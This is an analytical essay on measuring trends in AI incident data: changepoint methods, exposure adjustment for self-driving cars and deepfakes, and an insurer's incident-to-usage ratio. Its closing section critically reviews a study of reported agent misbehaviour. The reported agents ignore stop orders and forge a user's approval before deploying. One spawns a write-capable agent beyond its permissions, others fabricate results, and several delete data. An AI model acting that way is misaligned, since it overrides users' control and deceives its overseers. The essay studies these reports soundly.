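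The reference value, 4.93 incidents a month, is the rate at which the evidence for a level of 6 and the evidence for a level of 4 cancel out. Each incident is 1.5 times as probable at a level of 6 as at a level of 4, the same weak evidence that a single six gave about the weighted die. Each month that passes is evidence for the lower level, because a level of 6 should have produced more incidents in that time. A sum of 6.42 means that these six counts are about 13 times as probable at the higher level (1.5 to the power 6.42).

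A higher alarm level produces fewer false alarms but takes longer to detect a real rise. With the level at 5, a series that stays at 4 a month will produce a false alarm about once every 41 months on average, and a real move to 6 will take about five months to detect. Raising the level to 8 makes false alarms rarer than one a decade, but the average delay grows to seven or eight months. A regulator who would respond to an alarm by reading some case files can use the lower level. One who would suspend a product may want the higher level, unless three more months of the harm would be worse than a mistaken suspension.

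These figures are correct only if events are independent and the baseline is accurate. If incidents cluster, or if the regulator took the figure of 4 from an unusually quiet year, false alarms will be much more common.

### How long a real rise stays hidden

The number of events largely determines how quickly an analyst can detect a change. Suppose the level rises by 50%, and the analyst wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise while accepting a one-in-forty chance of a false alarm. If the old level produced m events a month, the rise adds 0.5 × nm events over n months. That excess has to be larger than 1.96 × √(nm) to stand out from chance, plus a margin of 0.84 × √(1.5 × nm) in case the new level happens to produce a low count. Solving for nm gives about 36, so the analyst has to wait until the old level would have produced about 36 events.

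| | 2 events a month | 20 events a month |
|---|---|---|
| Old level known exactly | 18 months | 2 months |
| Old level estimated from an equally long earlier period | 40 months | 4 months |
| Old level known, variance five times the mean | 7½ years | 9 months |

For a type of accident that happens once a year, the wait is 36 years even in the most favourable case. This is a strong reason to collect near misses as well.

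Reporting also takes time. Abraham and colleagues found an average of 170 days between a self-driving-car incident and its reports, while the median delay for deepfakes since 2021 was one day. The latest months of a series are therefore usually incomplete, and a rising count can appear to be levelling off. Analysts correct for this with "nowcasting", which estimates the missing reports from past delays. If only 60% of a month's incidents have usually been reported by this stage, a count of 6 becomes an estimate of 10. That estimate is less certain than an actual count of 10.

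### Finding the date of a change

A CUSUM chart shows that a level has probably risen, but analysts often want to know when. Changepoint methods search for dates at which the level of a series appears to shift. One of them, PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time), divides the series into segments so as to get the lowest score. The score is the sum of the squared distances of each count from its segment's average, plus a fixed penalty for every changepoint.

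For example, eight months might have counts of 4, 3, 5, 4, 7, 8, 6 and 7. As one segment, they have an average of 5.5, and their squared distances from it add up to 22. A break after the fourth month gives averages of 4 and 7 and reduces the sum to 4. PELT keeps this break because the reduction of 18 is larger than the penalty of 10. The best further break in the second half would reduce the sum by only 1, so PELT leaves it out. The "pruning" in the name refers to discarding dates that can't be part of the best answer, which keeps the calculation fast for long series.

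The number of breaks PELT reports depends heavily on the penalty. With a penalty of 0.5, it would report more breaks in the same eight months, and with no penalty, it could put a break wherever the count changed. Abraham and colleagues chose the penalty for the car data partly because the resulting breaks lined up with known events. This makes the breaks easier to interpret, but it also means their agreement with those events is not independent confirmation. For the deepfake data, they looked instead for a range of penalties that gave the same answer, which is a better safeguard.

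This version of PELT assumes that the months are independent and that the level is flat between breaks. If the level climbs steadily, PELT will fit a series of steps and give precise dates for jumps that never happened. It also uses squared distances, which suit data with similar scatter throughout, but counts vary more when their average is higher.

Hidden Markov models assume that the series moves between a few unobserved states, such as "quiet" and "busy", each with its own typical count. The chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one. The estimate of a month's state therefore depends on the months around it as well as its own count. Suppose quiet months average 4 incidents and busy ones 8, a quiet month has a 5% chance of being followed by a busy one, and a busy month has an 80% chance of being followed by another. A month with 7 incidents then has an 11% probability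 of being busy if the month before was quiet, and a 90% probability if the month before was busy.

This method suits a risk that flares up and subsides better than a permanent change, because the series can return to an earlier state. The analyst has to choose the number of states. Abraham and colleagues used six for cars to match the six phases of their framework, and they acknowledge that the counts were too sparse to choose the number formally. They also assumed that the counts within each state followed a bell curve, although 57% of the months had no incidents and none had more than four.

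### Searching until something turns up

Running a test with a 5% false-alarm rate more than once raises the chance of at least one false alarm. The OECD's working paper sorts incidents into 14 themes. If an analyst tested each theme, the tests were independent and nothing had changed, there would still be a 51% chance (1 − 0.95^14) that at least one theme showed a "significant" change. With a separate CUSUM chart for each theme, set as above, a false alarm would appear about every three months.

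The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so each theme has to pass at 0.36%. This is strict enough that it will miss some real changes. A more lenient method controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of reported findings that are false.

Abraham and colleagues examined 17 events that might have affected self-driving-car incidents, including fatal crashes and new regulations. They compared the six months before each event with the six months after and found no significant changes. At about 0.6 incidents a month, each six-month window contains only three or four incidents, so even a tripling would usually fail to reach significance. The researchers consider the null result informative and suggest that companies respond to crashes so quickly that the effects cancel out. That may be true, but this test provides little evidence for it.

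People can also search for a rise without running formal tests, by picking out the highest month in a series. For example, Stanford HAI highlights the OECD monitor's peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, against a six-month average of 326. Under the Poisson model, that peak is six standard deviations above the average, which is practically impossible by chance. But if the monitor's entries cluster as strongly as news reports do, with a variance 12 times the mean, the peak is less than two standard deviations above the average, and chance would produce a month that high every couple of years.

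Singling out a subgroup can mislead in the same way. In a survey by Stanford HAI and McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. If 400 organisations had answered each year, that would be a rise from about 10 to 16 out of 32, which could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 respondents, it would be a rise from 24 to 40 out of 80, which chance would be unlikely to produce. In either case, the unchanged 8% deserves at least as much attention as the rise.

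Choosing a break date after looking at the data also makes a false alarm more likely. An analyst who tries every month and keeps the split with the largest difference has run dozens of overlapping tests. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the difference between the periods before and after the break usually has to be about three standard errors instead of two. Measuring growth from an unusually low year, such as 2022 in the AI Incident Database, causes a similar error.

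### Before and after ChatGPT

Choosing the date for reasons unrelated to the data avoids that error. Raghupathi, Ren and Kulkarni (2026), in *Examining the Nature and Dimensions of Artificial Intelligence Incidents*, split 3,494 entries from the OECD's monitor at 30 November 2022, the day OpenAI released ChatGPT. They report that incidents rose 4.6-fold, from 12.0 to 95.9 a month.

Those monthly figures give a ratio of 8.0, not 4.6. They follow correctly from the paper's split of 1,288 incidents over the 107 months before the release and 2,206 over the 23 months after it. The 4.6 probably comes from dividing 107 by 23, which compares the lengths of the two periods rather than their incident rates.

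The 8.0 figure is also unreliable, because the paper's yearly totals contradict its split of incidents before and after ChatGPT's release. The paper counts 634 incidents in 2022, 892 in 2023 and 198 in the first ten months of 2024. Even including all of 2022, these add up to 1,724, well short of the 2,206 it places after the release. If we assign one-twelfth of the 2022 incidents to December, the yearly totals give about 22 incidents a month before the release and 50 a month after it, or 2.3 times as many.

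The same paper supports three different answers, and none of them measures ChatGPT's effect well. The yearly totals had already grown from 12 in 2014 to 634 in 2022, and in any growing series the later years will have a higher average than the earlier ones. A count that grew by a steady 25% a year for eleven years would average almost three times as much in its last two years as in its first nine.

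A fairer test is whether growth sped up. Incidents rose by 24% from 2021 to 2022 and by 41% from 2022 to 2023. Another 24% rise would have given about 785 incidents in 2023, and the actual count was a little over 100 higher. That excess is nearly four standard deviations under the Poisson model but fewer than two if the variance is five times the mean. Raghupathi and colleagues describe the higher rate as sustained through October 2024, but their yearly totals fall from 74 incidents a month in 2023 to about 20 a month in 2024. The drop probably reflects incomplete data more than a sudden improvement in safety.

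### Predicting the next total

All of these methods use past data, and an analyst with enough freedom can find a pattern in almost any past series. A forecast is a harder test because nobody can adjust it to fit a total that doesn't exist yet.

The AI Index totals provide an example. In early 2025, someone who believed incidents were growing by 56% a year would have predicted 364 for 2025, while someone who thought the 2024 rise was due to chance would have predicted about 233, the same as in 2024. The total was 362, which is strong evidence against the second view.

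Two years of data give only a rough estimate of the growth rate, so the close match with 364 is less impressive than it looks. Even under the Poisson model, the 95% range for that forecast is 265 to 502. A third forecaster, who expected the count to rise by the same number each year rather than the same percentage, would have predicted 317, and 362 is within the range of chance for that forecast too. The result supports growth but can't show that it is exponential.

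The forecasts for 2026 are further apart, at 562 if the percentage growth repeats, 491 if the last increase repeats and 362 if the count stays flat. But if the variance is five times the mean, the range around 562 is 317 to 997, which includes all three. One more yearly total may therefore do very little to show which forecast is based on the right assumption. Forecasting several years, or forecasting each month or type of incident separately, would give more chances to find out which assumptions are wrong.

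The forecasters should also agree beforehand on which database to use and when to read the total, because editors keep adding late entries. And they should agree on a range narrow enough that the total could fall outside it. Abraham and colleagues' forecast for self-driving cars ran from −0.9 to 2.5 incidents a month. A negative count is impossible, as they point out, so only a month with three or more incidents could have contradicted the forecast.

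## Is AI becoming riskier, or only more widely used?

The number of incidents in the AI Incident Database has risen by more than chance would produce, but people also use AI far more than they did a few years ago. Road-safety agencies account for changes in the amount of driving by dividing deaths by miles driven. Most kinds of AI have no comparable public measure of use, and their incidents reach the databases late and unevenly.

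Abraham and colleagues tried to correct for all of this at once, using methods epidemiologists developed for outbreaks with incomplete case reports. They tested their approach on self-driving cars, which have an official record to compare with, and on deepfakes, which don't.

### From a raw count to a phase

The researchers begin with nowcasting, which adjusts recent counts for reports that have not arrived yet. For deepfakes, reports of 97.7% of incidents since 2021 arrived within four months, so the researchers adjust only the last four months of the series. The adjustment can be as large as fivefold in the latest month, which would turn a count of 3 into 15 and make a single extra report add 5 to the estimate. The method assumes that reporting delays stay the same. Deepfake incidents from before 2019 often took years to surface, so using those delays would have greatly inflated the recent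 counts.

Exposure comes next, through a regression on the monthly counts. The deepfake version is

log(expected incidents) = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × time² + b₃ × media attention + log(exposure)

Statisticians call the last term an offset. Its coefficient is fixed at 1 rather than estimated. Moving the offset to the left-hand side gives log(expected incidents ÷ exposure), so the remaining terms describe the rate. A coefficient of 0.1 on time then means the rate is about 10.5% higher with each unit of time, because e^0.1 is 1.105. Using an offset also means assuming that expected incidents double if exposure doubles and nothing else changes. That is reasonable for miles driven on similar roads, but less obviously true of other measures of use.

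The media term is meant to remove incidents that reached the database only because people were paying attention. For deepfakes, the researchers measured attention by worldwide Google searches for the word "deepfake". The regression estimated 1.88 times as many incidents when searches were one standard deviation higher. This estimate is very uncertain. Its standard error implies a 95% range from 0.85 to 4.2, which includes 1, meaning no effect.

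A more basic problem is that harm itself draws attention. Suppose a new scam raises the true number of incidents in a month from 5 to 9, and the victims' stories push searches up by one standard deviation. The correction then raises the expected count to 9.4 (5 × 1.88), so the adjusted series shows a slightly safer month than normal and hides the effect of the scam. Leaving out the correction has the opposite fault, because it treats every extra report as an extra incident. Showing the results with and without the correction would at least give a range.

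Finally, the researchers look for regimes, or periods with different typical levels. They use a hidden Markov model for the cars and the changepoint method PELT for deepfakes. They then use separate rules to assign one of six phases, based on how many standard deviations the series is from its own average and on its slope over three months.

| Phase | Meaning | Rule for self-driving cars |
|---|---|---|
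| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has observed an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one | No incidents |
| Rare occurrence | Scattered incidents at a very low rate | Below −0.3, rising |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls | Any level, rising |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a persistently high level | +0.3 or above, not rising |
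| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but at a lower rate and with less severe harm | From −0.3 to +0.3, not rising |
| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild because controls work | Below −0.3, not rising |

The phases have sensible meanings, and each suggests a different response, from simple monitoring to audits and mandatory reports. But the rules for assigning them are much cruder. A series can count as "mitigated" without any evidence that someone mitigated the risk, and every month that fits the rule for rare occurrence also fits the rule for rapid expansion.

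When data are sparse, a single report can determine a month's phase. The car series averages 0.62 incidents a month, so a month with one incident is about 0.44 standard deviations above average. Under the published threshold of +0.3, such a month is "endemic and unmitigated" unless the series is rising, and 39 of the 128 months would be in that phase. The paper's results include only 13 months in that phase and classify the other 26 as "endemic and mitigated", which fits a threshold of +0.5. The choice of threshold therefore determines whether a fifth of the months count as uncontrolled or controlled. Neither of the "rare" phases appears, because any month with an incident is above average.

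### Self-driving cars against California's records

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. These records don't depend on journalists, so Abraham and colleagues treated the collisions as the closest available approximation to the truth. They compared them with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database. Its 75 incidents go back to July 2014, but the comparison uses only those from January 2019 to February 2025, the period that both sources cover. (The paper counts this as 85 months, although the dates span 74.)

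The monthly correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. One series therefore accounts for about 1.5% of the variation in the other. Shifting the database's series by two months, to allow for slow reporting, raised the correlation only to 0.199, and no shift of up to six months made it statistically significant.

The researchers then assigned phases to both series separately. The phases agreed in 15.3% of months, when chance alone would have produced 9.7%. A statistic called Cohen's kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

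κ = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.062

A kappa of 1 would be perfect agreement. The score slightly understates how well the database matches California's records, because the database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had at least one collision in every month, so the two could never agree in those 46. Agreement was still poor in the remaining 39 months, when the phases matched 13 times, or a third of the time, against roughly a fifth by chance.

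PELT detected five changepoints in the official series and three in the database's. Two appeared in both series, in February 2021 and November 2024. The other three official changepoints, in April 2020, December 2021 and August 2023, had no match in the database's series. They probably reflect the pandemic and the troubles of Cruise, then one of the two main operators.

Even the two matches are weaker evidence than they seem. All six dates that PELT found in the two series fall a multiple of five months after January 2019. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, and the software was probably checking only every fifth month for a break. That would leave 14 candidate dates, and three picked from them at random would match at least two of the five official dates about a quarter of the time.

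The Cruise case shows that the database count can even rise while collisions fall. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its cars after one struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its officially recorded collisions dropped from between six and eight a month to almost none, but incidents in the database went up because the press was covering the story. The researchers had not corrected the car data for media coverage because they reasoned that spikes in coverage are short and don't systematically bias reporting.

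The two records also cover different things. California's includes every reportable collision, however minor, but only in California. The database includes newsworthy events from anywhere, and its 75 "self-driving" incidents include a navigation app's directions during a wildfire and allegations about how Tesla marketed its driver-assistance software. Even if both records were perfect, they would not match closely. The comparison is good evidence that the database can't track the number of collisions, but weaker evidence that it can't track severe failures, which reporters are much less likely to miss.

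### What the mileage can support

The official mileage can be used to calculate an incident rate, at least for December 2020 to November 2024. In those four years, the cars drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. Abraham and colleagues fitted a straight line to the monthly rate and found that it fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. They take this as a sign that the incidents are due to more driving rather than more danger.

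The p-value for the fall was 0.274, meaning that a slope at least this steep, up or down, would appear 27% of the time if the true rate had not changed. The 95% interval for the monthly change, calculated from that p-value, runs from about −0.065 to +0.019. With an average rate of 1.67, that range includes anything from incidents nearly disappearing to the rate rising by about 70% over the four years. The result is therefore too imprecise to show that the cars became safer or to rule out that they became considerably more dangerous.

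The count of incidents was also flat over these years, so there was no rise that extra driving could explain. The rate also divides incidents from several jurisdictions by miles driven only in California. If companies expanded into other states, incidents there would push the calculated rate up even if every car were as safe as before. The researchers note that 1.67 is close to human drivers' rate of police-reported crashes, about 2.1 per million miles, but they rightly warn against the comparison. Companies filed 793 collision reports with California, far more than the database's 75 incidents, so the 1.67 mostly reflects what the press chose to cover.

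The paper does not give the trend in California's official collisions per official mile. That would have been a better test, because both figures come from mandatory reports by the same companies in the same territory.

The full decade offers a stronger hint that the rate fell. According to the paper, self-driving deployment grew roughly a hundredfold between 2014 and 2025. In one of its regressions, monthly incidents rose by 44% every 37 months, or about 3.5-fold over the whole period, so recorded incidents per mile must have fallen enormously. But some of that fall is surely because such incidents became less newsworthy. A Waymo car's collision with a bus was news in February 2016, and the same collision today might not be added to the database.

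### Deepfakes and GitHub stars

Nobody counts how many deepfakes people make. As a substitute, Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share software and star projects they like. They added up the stars of eight popular tools for swapping faces or cloning voices, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They used the resulting index as the measure of exposure for 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025.

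With exposure and media attention removed, PELT detected a shift in the series to a higher level in March 2022, which lasted for 43 months, until the data ended. The researchers call this an irreversible change from a dormant risk to an endemic one. They also see the 2022 date as a success for the method, because the raw count didn't surge until 2023.

Stars are a poor measure of use, though. Someone can star a program and never run it, and a fraudster can make thousands of videos with it without starring it. Commercial services have no stars. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) lists several websites that sold deepfakes, as well as Zao, whose code is closed. If fraudsters moved from free software to paid services, the index would miss it.

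The paper's more detailed version of the analysis, which divides the same months into five periods, shows how much the choice of denominator matters.

| Period | Incidents per month | Adjusted level (standard deviations from average) |
|---|---|---|
| Mar 2017 – Jun 2020 | 0.2 | −0.05 |
| Jul 2020 – Sep 2021 | 0.3 | −1.01 |
| Oct 2021 – Dec 2022 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| Jan 2023 – Jan 2025 | 6.7 | +0.69 |
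| Feb 2025 – Sep 2025 | 13.2 | +0.05 |

In 2025, the database recorded 66 times as many deepfake incidents a month as in the first period, but the adjusted levels are almost the same. Under the six-phase rules, these last eight months count as "rare and mitigated". The researchers acknowledge that the risk may have returned to normal, or the stars may just have grown faster than the incidents.

Another reason for the odd result is that the regression includes time and time squared. The adjusted level is the gap between the actual count and the regression's expected count, so any smooth growth in the rate becomes part of the expected count, and only departures from the curve remain. If deepfake tools grew steadily more harmful per user for eight years, the adjusted level could stay close to zero throughout. This method is reasonable for detecting sudden changes but bad for finding out whether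 a risk has risen.

The date of the break is also uncertain. The database probably contains about seven deepfake incidents from March to December 2022, the first ten months of the supposedly higher level. It also took in unusually few reports that year. The adjusted level uses the logarithm of the count, which is undefined for zero, so the many months before 2022 with no deepfake incidents must have needed a substitute value. The paper doesn't state that value, although it could largely determine how low the "dormant" years appear.

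The researchers varied several settings and always found a low period followed by a high one, which is somewhat reassuring, but the date of the change varied. One check put the main break in September 2021, even though it used the same 24-month half-life and PELT penalty as the main analysis. In the five-period version, the jump to the highest level comes in January 2023. When choosing how much random variation to allow in the regression, the researchers rejected the value that fitted the data best because it left too little structure for PELT to find breaks in. The other values they tried also produced a break, but the result is less convincing because they chose the model partly for leaving something to detect.

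### Did new tools cause the break?

The face-swapping tools Roop and FaceFusion did not exist at the time of the March 2022 break, although Abraham and colleagues write that the break coincides with the tools' mainstream release. Ecosyste.ms, a service that indexes open-source software, dates Roop's GitHub page to 28 May 2023, fourteen months after the break, and FaceFusion's to 17 August 2023. A survey of deepfake software, *Generating and Detecting Various Types of Fake Image and Audio Content* (2025), gives dates within a month of these. The public-health paper's own appendix describes Roop as the tool that set off the "2023 viral explosion".

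Moving the break to January 2023 wouldn't help, since that is still four months before Roop's release. Older free face-swapping tools don't fit either, because *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* dates FaceSwap to 2017 and DeepFaceLab to 2018, years before any of the proposed breaks.

The explanation also conflicts with the method. The researchers had already divided incidents by the availability of tools, measured in stars. A popular new tool's stars raise the exposure index, so the adjusted level should rise only if incidents grow faster than the index. Roop collected almost 30,000 stars, so if it caused fraud in proportion to its popularity, the adjustment would have removed that increase.

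A claim about what works against deepfakes rests on the same thin data. The researchers compared the three months before and after each of 22 laws, policies and initiatives. They report that TikTok's August 2020 policy update reduced the risk significantly, while later international agreements did not. They infer that rules work when they apply to a platform that can enforce them. That is plausible, but in 2020 the database recorded one incident every three to five months, so the six months around TikTok's update probably contained one or two. With so few events, a statistically significant drop mostly reflects how the regression handles months with no incidents.

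Deepfake incidents rose from less than one a month to 13 a month, an increase far too large for chance. Reporting would have to have improved enormously to explain all of it. But the data can't show whether the average user of deepfake tools does more harm than before, because nobody knows how many users there are.

### Experts or automatic triggers?

After the self-driving test, Abraham and colleagues reject using such a system as an automatic trigger, for instance to have a regulator open an investigation when a series enters rapid expansion. They argue that people who know the technology should decide the phase, with the statistics as one input, much as health agencies declared the phases of the COVID-19 pandemic from incomplete case counts.

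A trigger based on the database's counts could have raised an alarm when Cruise took its cars off the road, whereas anyone who read the articles would have known that the danger had just decreased. Experts can also see whether anyone can act on the finding. After a self-driving Uber killed a pedestrian in 2018, regulators knew which company to call, and Uber stopped testing, but nobody can recall face-swapping software that thousands of anonymous people have copied.

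Declarations by people can also go wrong. In the paper's example, the AI Incident Database's blog stated in early 2026 that deepfake fraud was "now a default business model". Four days later, The Guardian ran a headline about fraud on "an industrial scale" and attributed it to a study. The researchers conclude that such declarations need a more careful process, since the public clearly wants them.

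To show that experts can do better, the researchers analyzed the self-driving incidents without using the official record. They excluded Tesla's cars, because a human driver supervises those, and assumed that companies rarely make their cars less safe. On that assumption, risk depends on miles driven, so they looked for when companies started or stopped driving. They identified Waymo's first incident in February 2016, Cruise's arrival in the data in June 2022 and Cruise's exit in October 2023, and concluded that this method had found two of the most important changes in the official series.

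This is a demonstration by the authors, and it falls well short of a test. They had already seen California's data when they made their choices, and no outside panel took part. They gave the algorithm a correlation, a kappa and a count of matching changepoints, but didn't score their own judgement in the same way. The official changepoints closest to their two Cruise dates are December 2021 and August 2023, six months and two months away. By the standard they applied to the algorithm, a match in the same month, they found none. (The August date may well be the October suspension, given PELT's apparent five-month steps, in which case they got one right that the algorithm missed.)

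The experts also assumed that the cars were not becoming more dangerous per mile. This assumption matters even more, because a phase is supposed to describe that kind of change. The researchers concede that their reasoning identifies changes in deployment, not in the underlying risk. It would have failed if a company had released a faulty software update while driving the same number of miles.

A fair test would be simple enough to run. Researchers would give several specialists the database's entries up to a certain month, without the official record, and ask each to identify the phase. They would repeat this for many months and score the answers against California's data. They should also test an algorithm that has the same extra information as the specialists, such as which companies were operating. Until someone does this, the cases show that the automatic method performs badly on this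 database, but not that experts perform better.

### An insurer's ratio of incidents to use

Insurers need a rate more urgently than most, because they have to set a price. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, present an attempt by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI systems, to find an equivalent of deaths per mile for the most advanced AI. It divides an index of incidents by an index of usage, both set to 1 in 2023. By 2025, the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26:

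3.77 ÷ 19.26 = 0.196

A lower ratio means fewer incidents per unit of use, so this is a fall of about 80% in two years. (In a few places the paper calls it the "usage-to-incidents ratio", but the calculation has incidents on top.)

The incident index averages four series: relevant entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits about generative AI, and safety disclosures from OpenAI and from Anthropic, such as banned accounts and reports of child abuse material. The usage index averages ChatGPT's weekly users, Gemini's monthly users, daily ChatGPT messages, the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that models process, and business spending on access to models. Business spending counts twice to balance the consumer measures.

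Trout and colleagues checked whether the result depended on any one series. When they left out one series at a time, the ratio of incidents to usage fell to between 11.2% and 30.9% of its 2023 level. When they left out one or two, the ratio fell in 44 of 45 combinations, and the exception was due to missing data for 2023. So usage almost certainly grew faster than these measures of incidents.

It is less clear whether AI became safer per use, because the incident index depends on the share of incidents that get recorded as well as the rate at which they occur. If the recorded share halved as chatbot failures became old news, the true rate fell to about 39% of its 2023 level instead of 20%. For reporting to explain the whole decline, the recorded share would have had to fall by 80%, which seems like a lot for lawsuits but not impossible for news stories. The researchers suspect that underreporting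 is growing.

Usage has a similar problem. Newer models often reason at length before answering, so one question can take many times more tokens than it did in 2023. Google also runs AI on ordinary searches, which adds tokens even though nobody chose to use a chatbot. ChatGPT's weekly users grew more slowly than the other measures, and leaving them out raises the usage index from 19 to almost 34. The size of the fall therefore depends on whether "use" means people, text or money.

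The comparison closest to like for like avoids some of these problems by using a single company, and it shows by far the smallest decline. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by only 12.5%. The combined ratio fell by an average of 56% a year. Better detection at OpenAI may have hidden part of the improvement by finding more violations.

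The paper argues that its conclusion is conservative because some flaws, such as duplicate complaints and blocked attempts, inflate the number of incidents. But the index starts at 1, so inflation by the same proportion every year cancels out. These flaws would hide part of the decline only if the inflation grew over time.

An insurer of AI systems has an interest in showing that they are becoming insurable, but the paper acknowledges that its data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions, with only three yearly values. It also acknowledges that the incident index mixes actual harms, attempts that a company stopped, and allegations in court. A ratio for one product and one kind of harm would be more useful, such as deleted files per thousand coding tasks in which the agent had permission to delete. The exposure would then count the occasions on which that harm could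 happen, but only the developers have those numbers.

### More use means more harm unless the rate falls as fast

If the insurer's figures are taken at face value, AI had one-fifth as many incidents per use in 2025 as in 2023, but almost four times as many in total, because there was 19 times as much use. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents in 2023. If the rate per use had stayed the same, there would have been about 19,000 in 2025. With the measured fall in the rate, there would have been 3,770. The rate would have had to fall by 95% to keep the number at 1,000.

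Someone deciding whether to use a coding agent mainly needs the rate, because it describes the risk of each task. A hospital, a police fraud unit or an insurer needs the total, because it has to deal with every case that arrives. A government may need the rate to regulate the systems and the total to plan help for victims.

Total harm also depends on how bad each incident is. If the average harm per incident doubled while incidents rose 3.77-fold, total harm would be about 7.5 times as high. Trout and colleagues believe the worst cases are becoming more severe. Their example from 2022 is an Air Canada chatbot that invented a refund policy. By 2025, families were suing AI companies over deaths. Part of that change could occur without AI becoming more dangerous, because the worst of 3,770 incidents will usually be worse than the worst of 1,000.

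## What does the reported rise in AI agents acting against their users show?

Newspapers don't report most losses caused by coding agents, so databases built from news stories contain few of them. Programmers do complain about them on X, often with a screenshot. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) searched X for such posts and found 65 incidents in the 32 days from 12 October 2025 and 319 in the 32 days to 12 March 2026, nearly five times as many. The three work at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. The UK AI Security Institute funded the work, which has continued as the Loss of Control Observatory.

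The count covers much more than scheming, which requires both misalignment and concealment. An incident is "scheming-related" if there is credible evidence of either one, so the count includes agents that openly ignore an order.

### From 3.4 million posts to 698 incidents

The search picked out posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting deception or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The researchers wanted transcripts because they show what the system did, not just what somebody thought of it. Shared links are better evidence than images because users can't alter them. But for agents that work outside a chat window, the only evidence is usually screenshots, which users can fake.

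A cheap language model then screened the posts, with instructions to keep any doubtful ones. Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model from Anthropic, scored each remaining post from 0 to 9.

| Stage | Number left | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 | |
| Posts kept after screening | 183,420 | 5.4% |
| Posts that scored 5 or more | 895 | 0.5% |
| Distinct incidents | 698 | 78% |

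Scores of 0 to 2 are for irrelevant posts, ordinary errors and claims without evidence. Scores of 3 and 4 are for behaviour that still has a plausible innocent explanation. A 5 requires a transcript or screenshot that makes misalignment or concealment a more likely explanation than an innocent one, although the evidence may be incomplete or the behaviour minor. A 7 is for a case that should worry a sceptical expert, and a 9 is for a case that is unambiguous and serious.

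Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored 5, the lowest score that counts as an incident. Another 152 scored 6, 29 scored 7 and one scored 8. In the incident that scored 8, an agent proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a maintainer rejected the change, the agent published a blog post attacking him by name.

Removing duplicates mattered a great deal, because 112 of the 895 posts were about a single event. An agent built with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for personal agents, had deleted hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly ordered it to stop. The researchers first grouped posts with similar wording. They then merged groups that named the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days, provided the texts were at least slightly alike. Finally, they reviewed every group of three or more posts. (They call this review manual, although their list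 of software gives Claude Opus 4.6 as the tool for it.)

This procedure can make mistakes in both directions. The merging step combined six unrelated deletions by Claude into one incident, and the review separated them. The review did not cover pairs of posts. As deletions become more common, more unrelated ones will fall within the same 60 days, so wrongly merging them would make the rise look smaller than it was.

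The review also counted five posts about Replit, another coding agent, as five separate incidents. Judging by the paper's descriptions, two of those posts were later reports of events already on the list and a third was a round-up of several agents' failures, which leaves two events. Three extra incidents out of 698 hardly matter, but they were missed at the most careful step of the process.

### Bugs, confessions and forged approvals

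The collection shows that some behaviour known from laboratory tests also occurs in ordinary use. In one case, Claude wrote itself a message in the user's name ("Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy"), put the website online and later claimed that the user had sent the message. In another, a Gemini agent allowed only to plan reportedly started a second agent that was allowed to write.

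If even one of these reports is authentic, this behavior can occur outside a laboratory. The reason is less clear. Language models work by continuing a text, and a model that continues past the end of its own turn may write the user's next line and then treat it as something the user wrote. That would be a dangerous fault, but it wouldn't require any plan to deceive.

Some incidents look like ordinary bugs. In one of the six Claude deletions, a script removed about ten times as many bookmarks as intended. Another deletion wiped a Downloads folder through unchecked symlinks, which work much like the junctions behind the 55,550 files deleted in September 2026. Both posts scored at least 5, even though the scoring instructions were to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors. The six cases aren't a random sample, since they were the ones that needed sorting out, but finding two probable bugs among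 them is some reason to doubt the scores.

The evidence for other incidents comes partly from the agent's own confession. One agent said it had invented trading results "to sound authoritative", and another said it had faked evidence of fixing a bug "so you'd stop being angry". The fabrications may well have happened, but the stated motives are weak evidence of why. When an angry user accuses a chatbot of lying, it will often agree, whatever caused the error. The psychologists who trained apes made a similar mistake when they prompted the signs they hoped to see.

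The most harmful cases are often the weakest evidence of scheming. Claude Code destroyed a system that held two and a half years of students' work. An agent at Amazon's cloud business deleted and rebuilt an environment, causing a 13-hour outage. A third agent gave away about $270,000 in cryptocurrency after a stranger manipulated it. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that misunderstood instructions and poor judgement could explain such cases better than a hidden goal. They also found that most of the harm in the cases they collected was limited or easy to reverse.

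### A check on 52 posts

To test the scores, the researchers selected 52 posts, including examples of each behaviour they had identified and posts with no sign of scheming. Two experts scored every post once, and nine language models each scored every post three times. The researchers measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises each disagreement by the square of its size, so a five-point gap counts 25 times as much as a one-point gap. Agreement between the two experts was 0.70. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the nine models, had an agreement of 0.77 with the experts' consensus.

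The researchers describe this as better than agreement between humans, but the comparison favours the model because the consensus is mostly an average of two people's scores. Averaging cancels some of their individual errors, so the consensus is easier to agree with than one person's scores. If kappa behaves like an ordinary correlation, a third expert as reliable as the first two would reach about 0.76 (0.70 ÷ √0.85), which is about as well as the model did.

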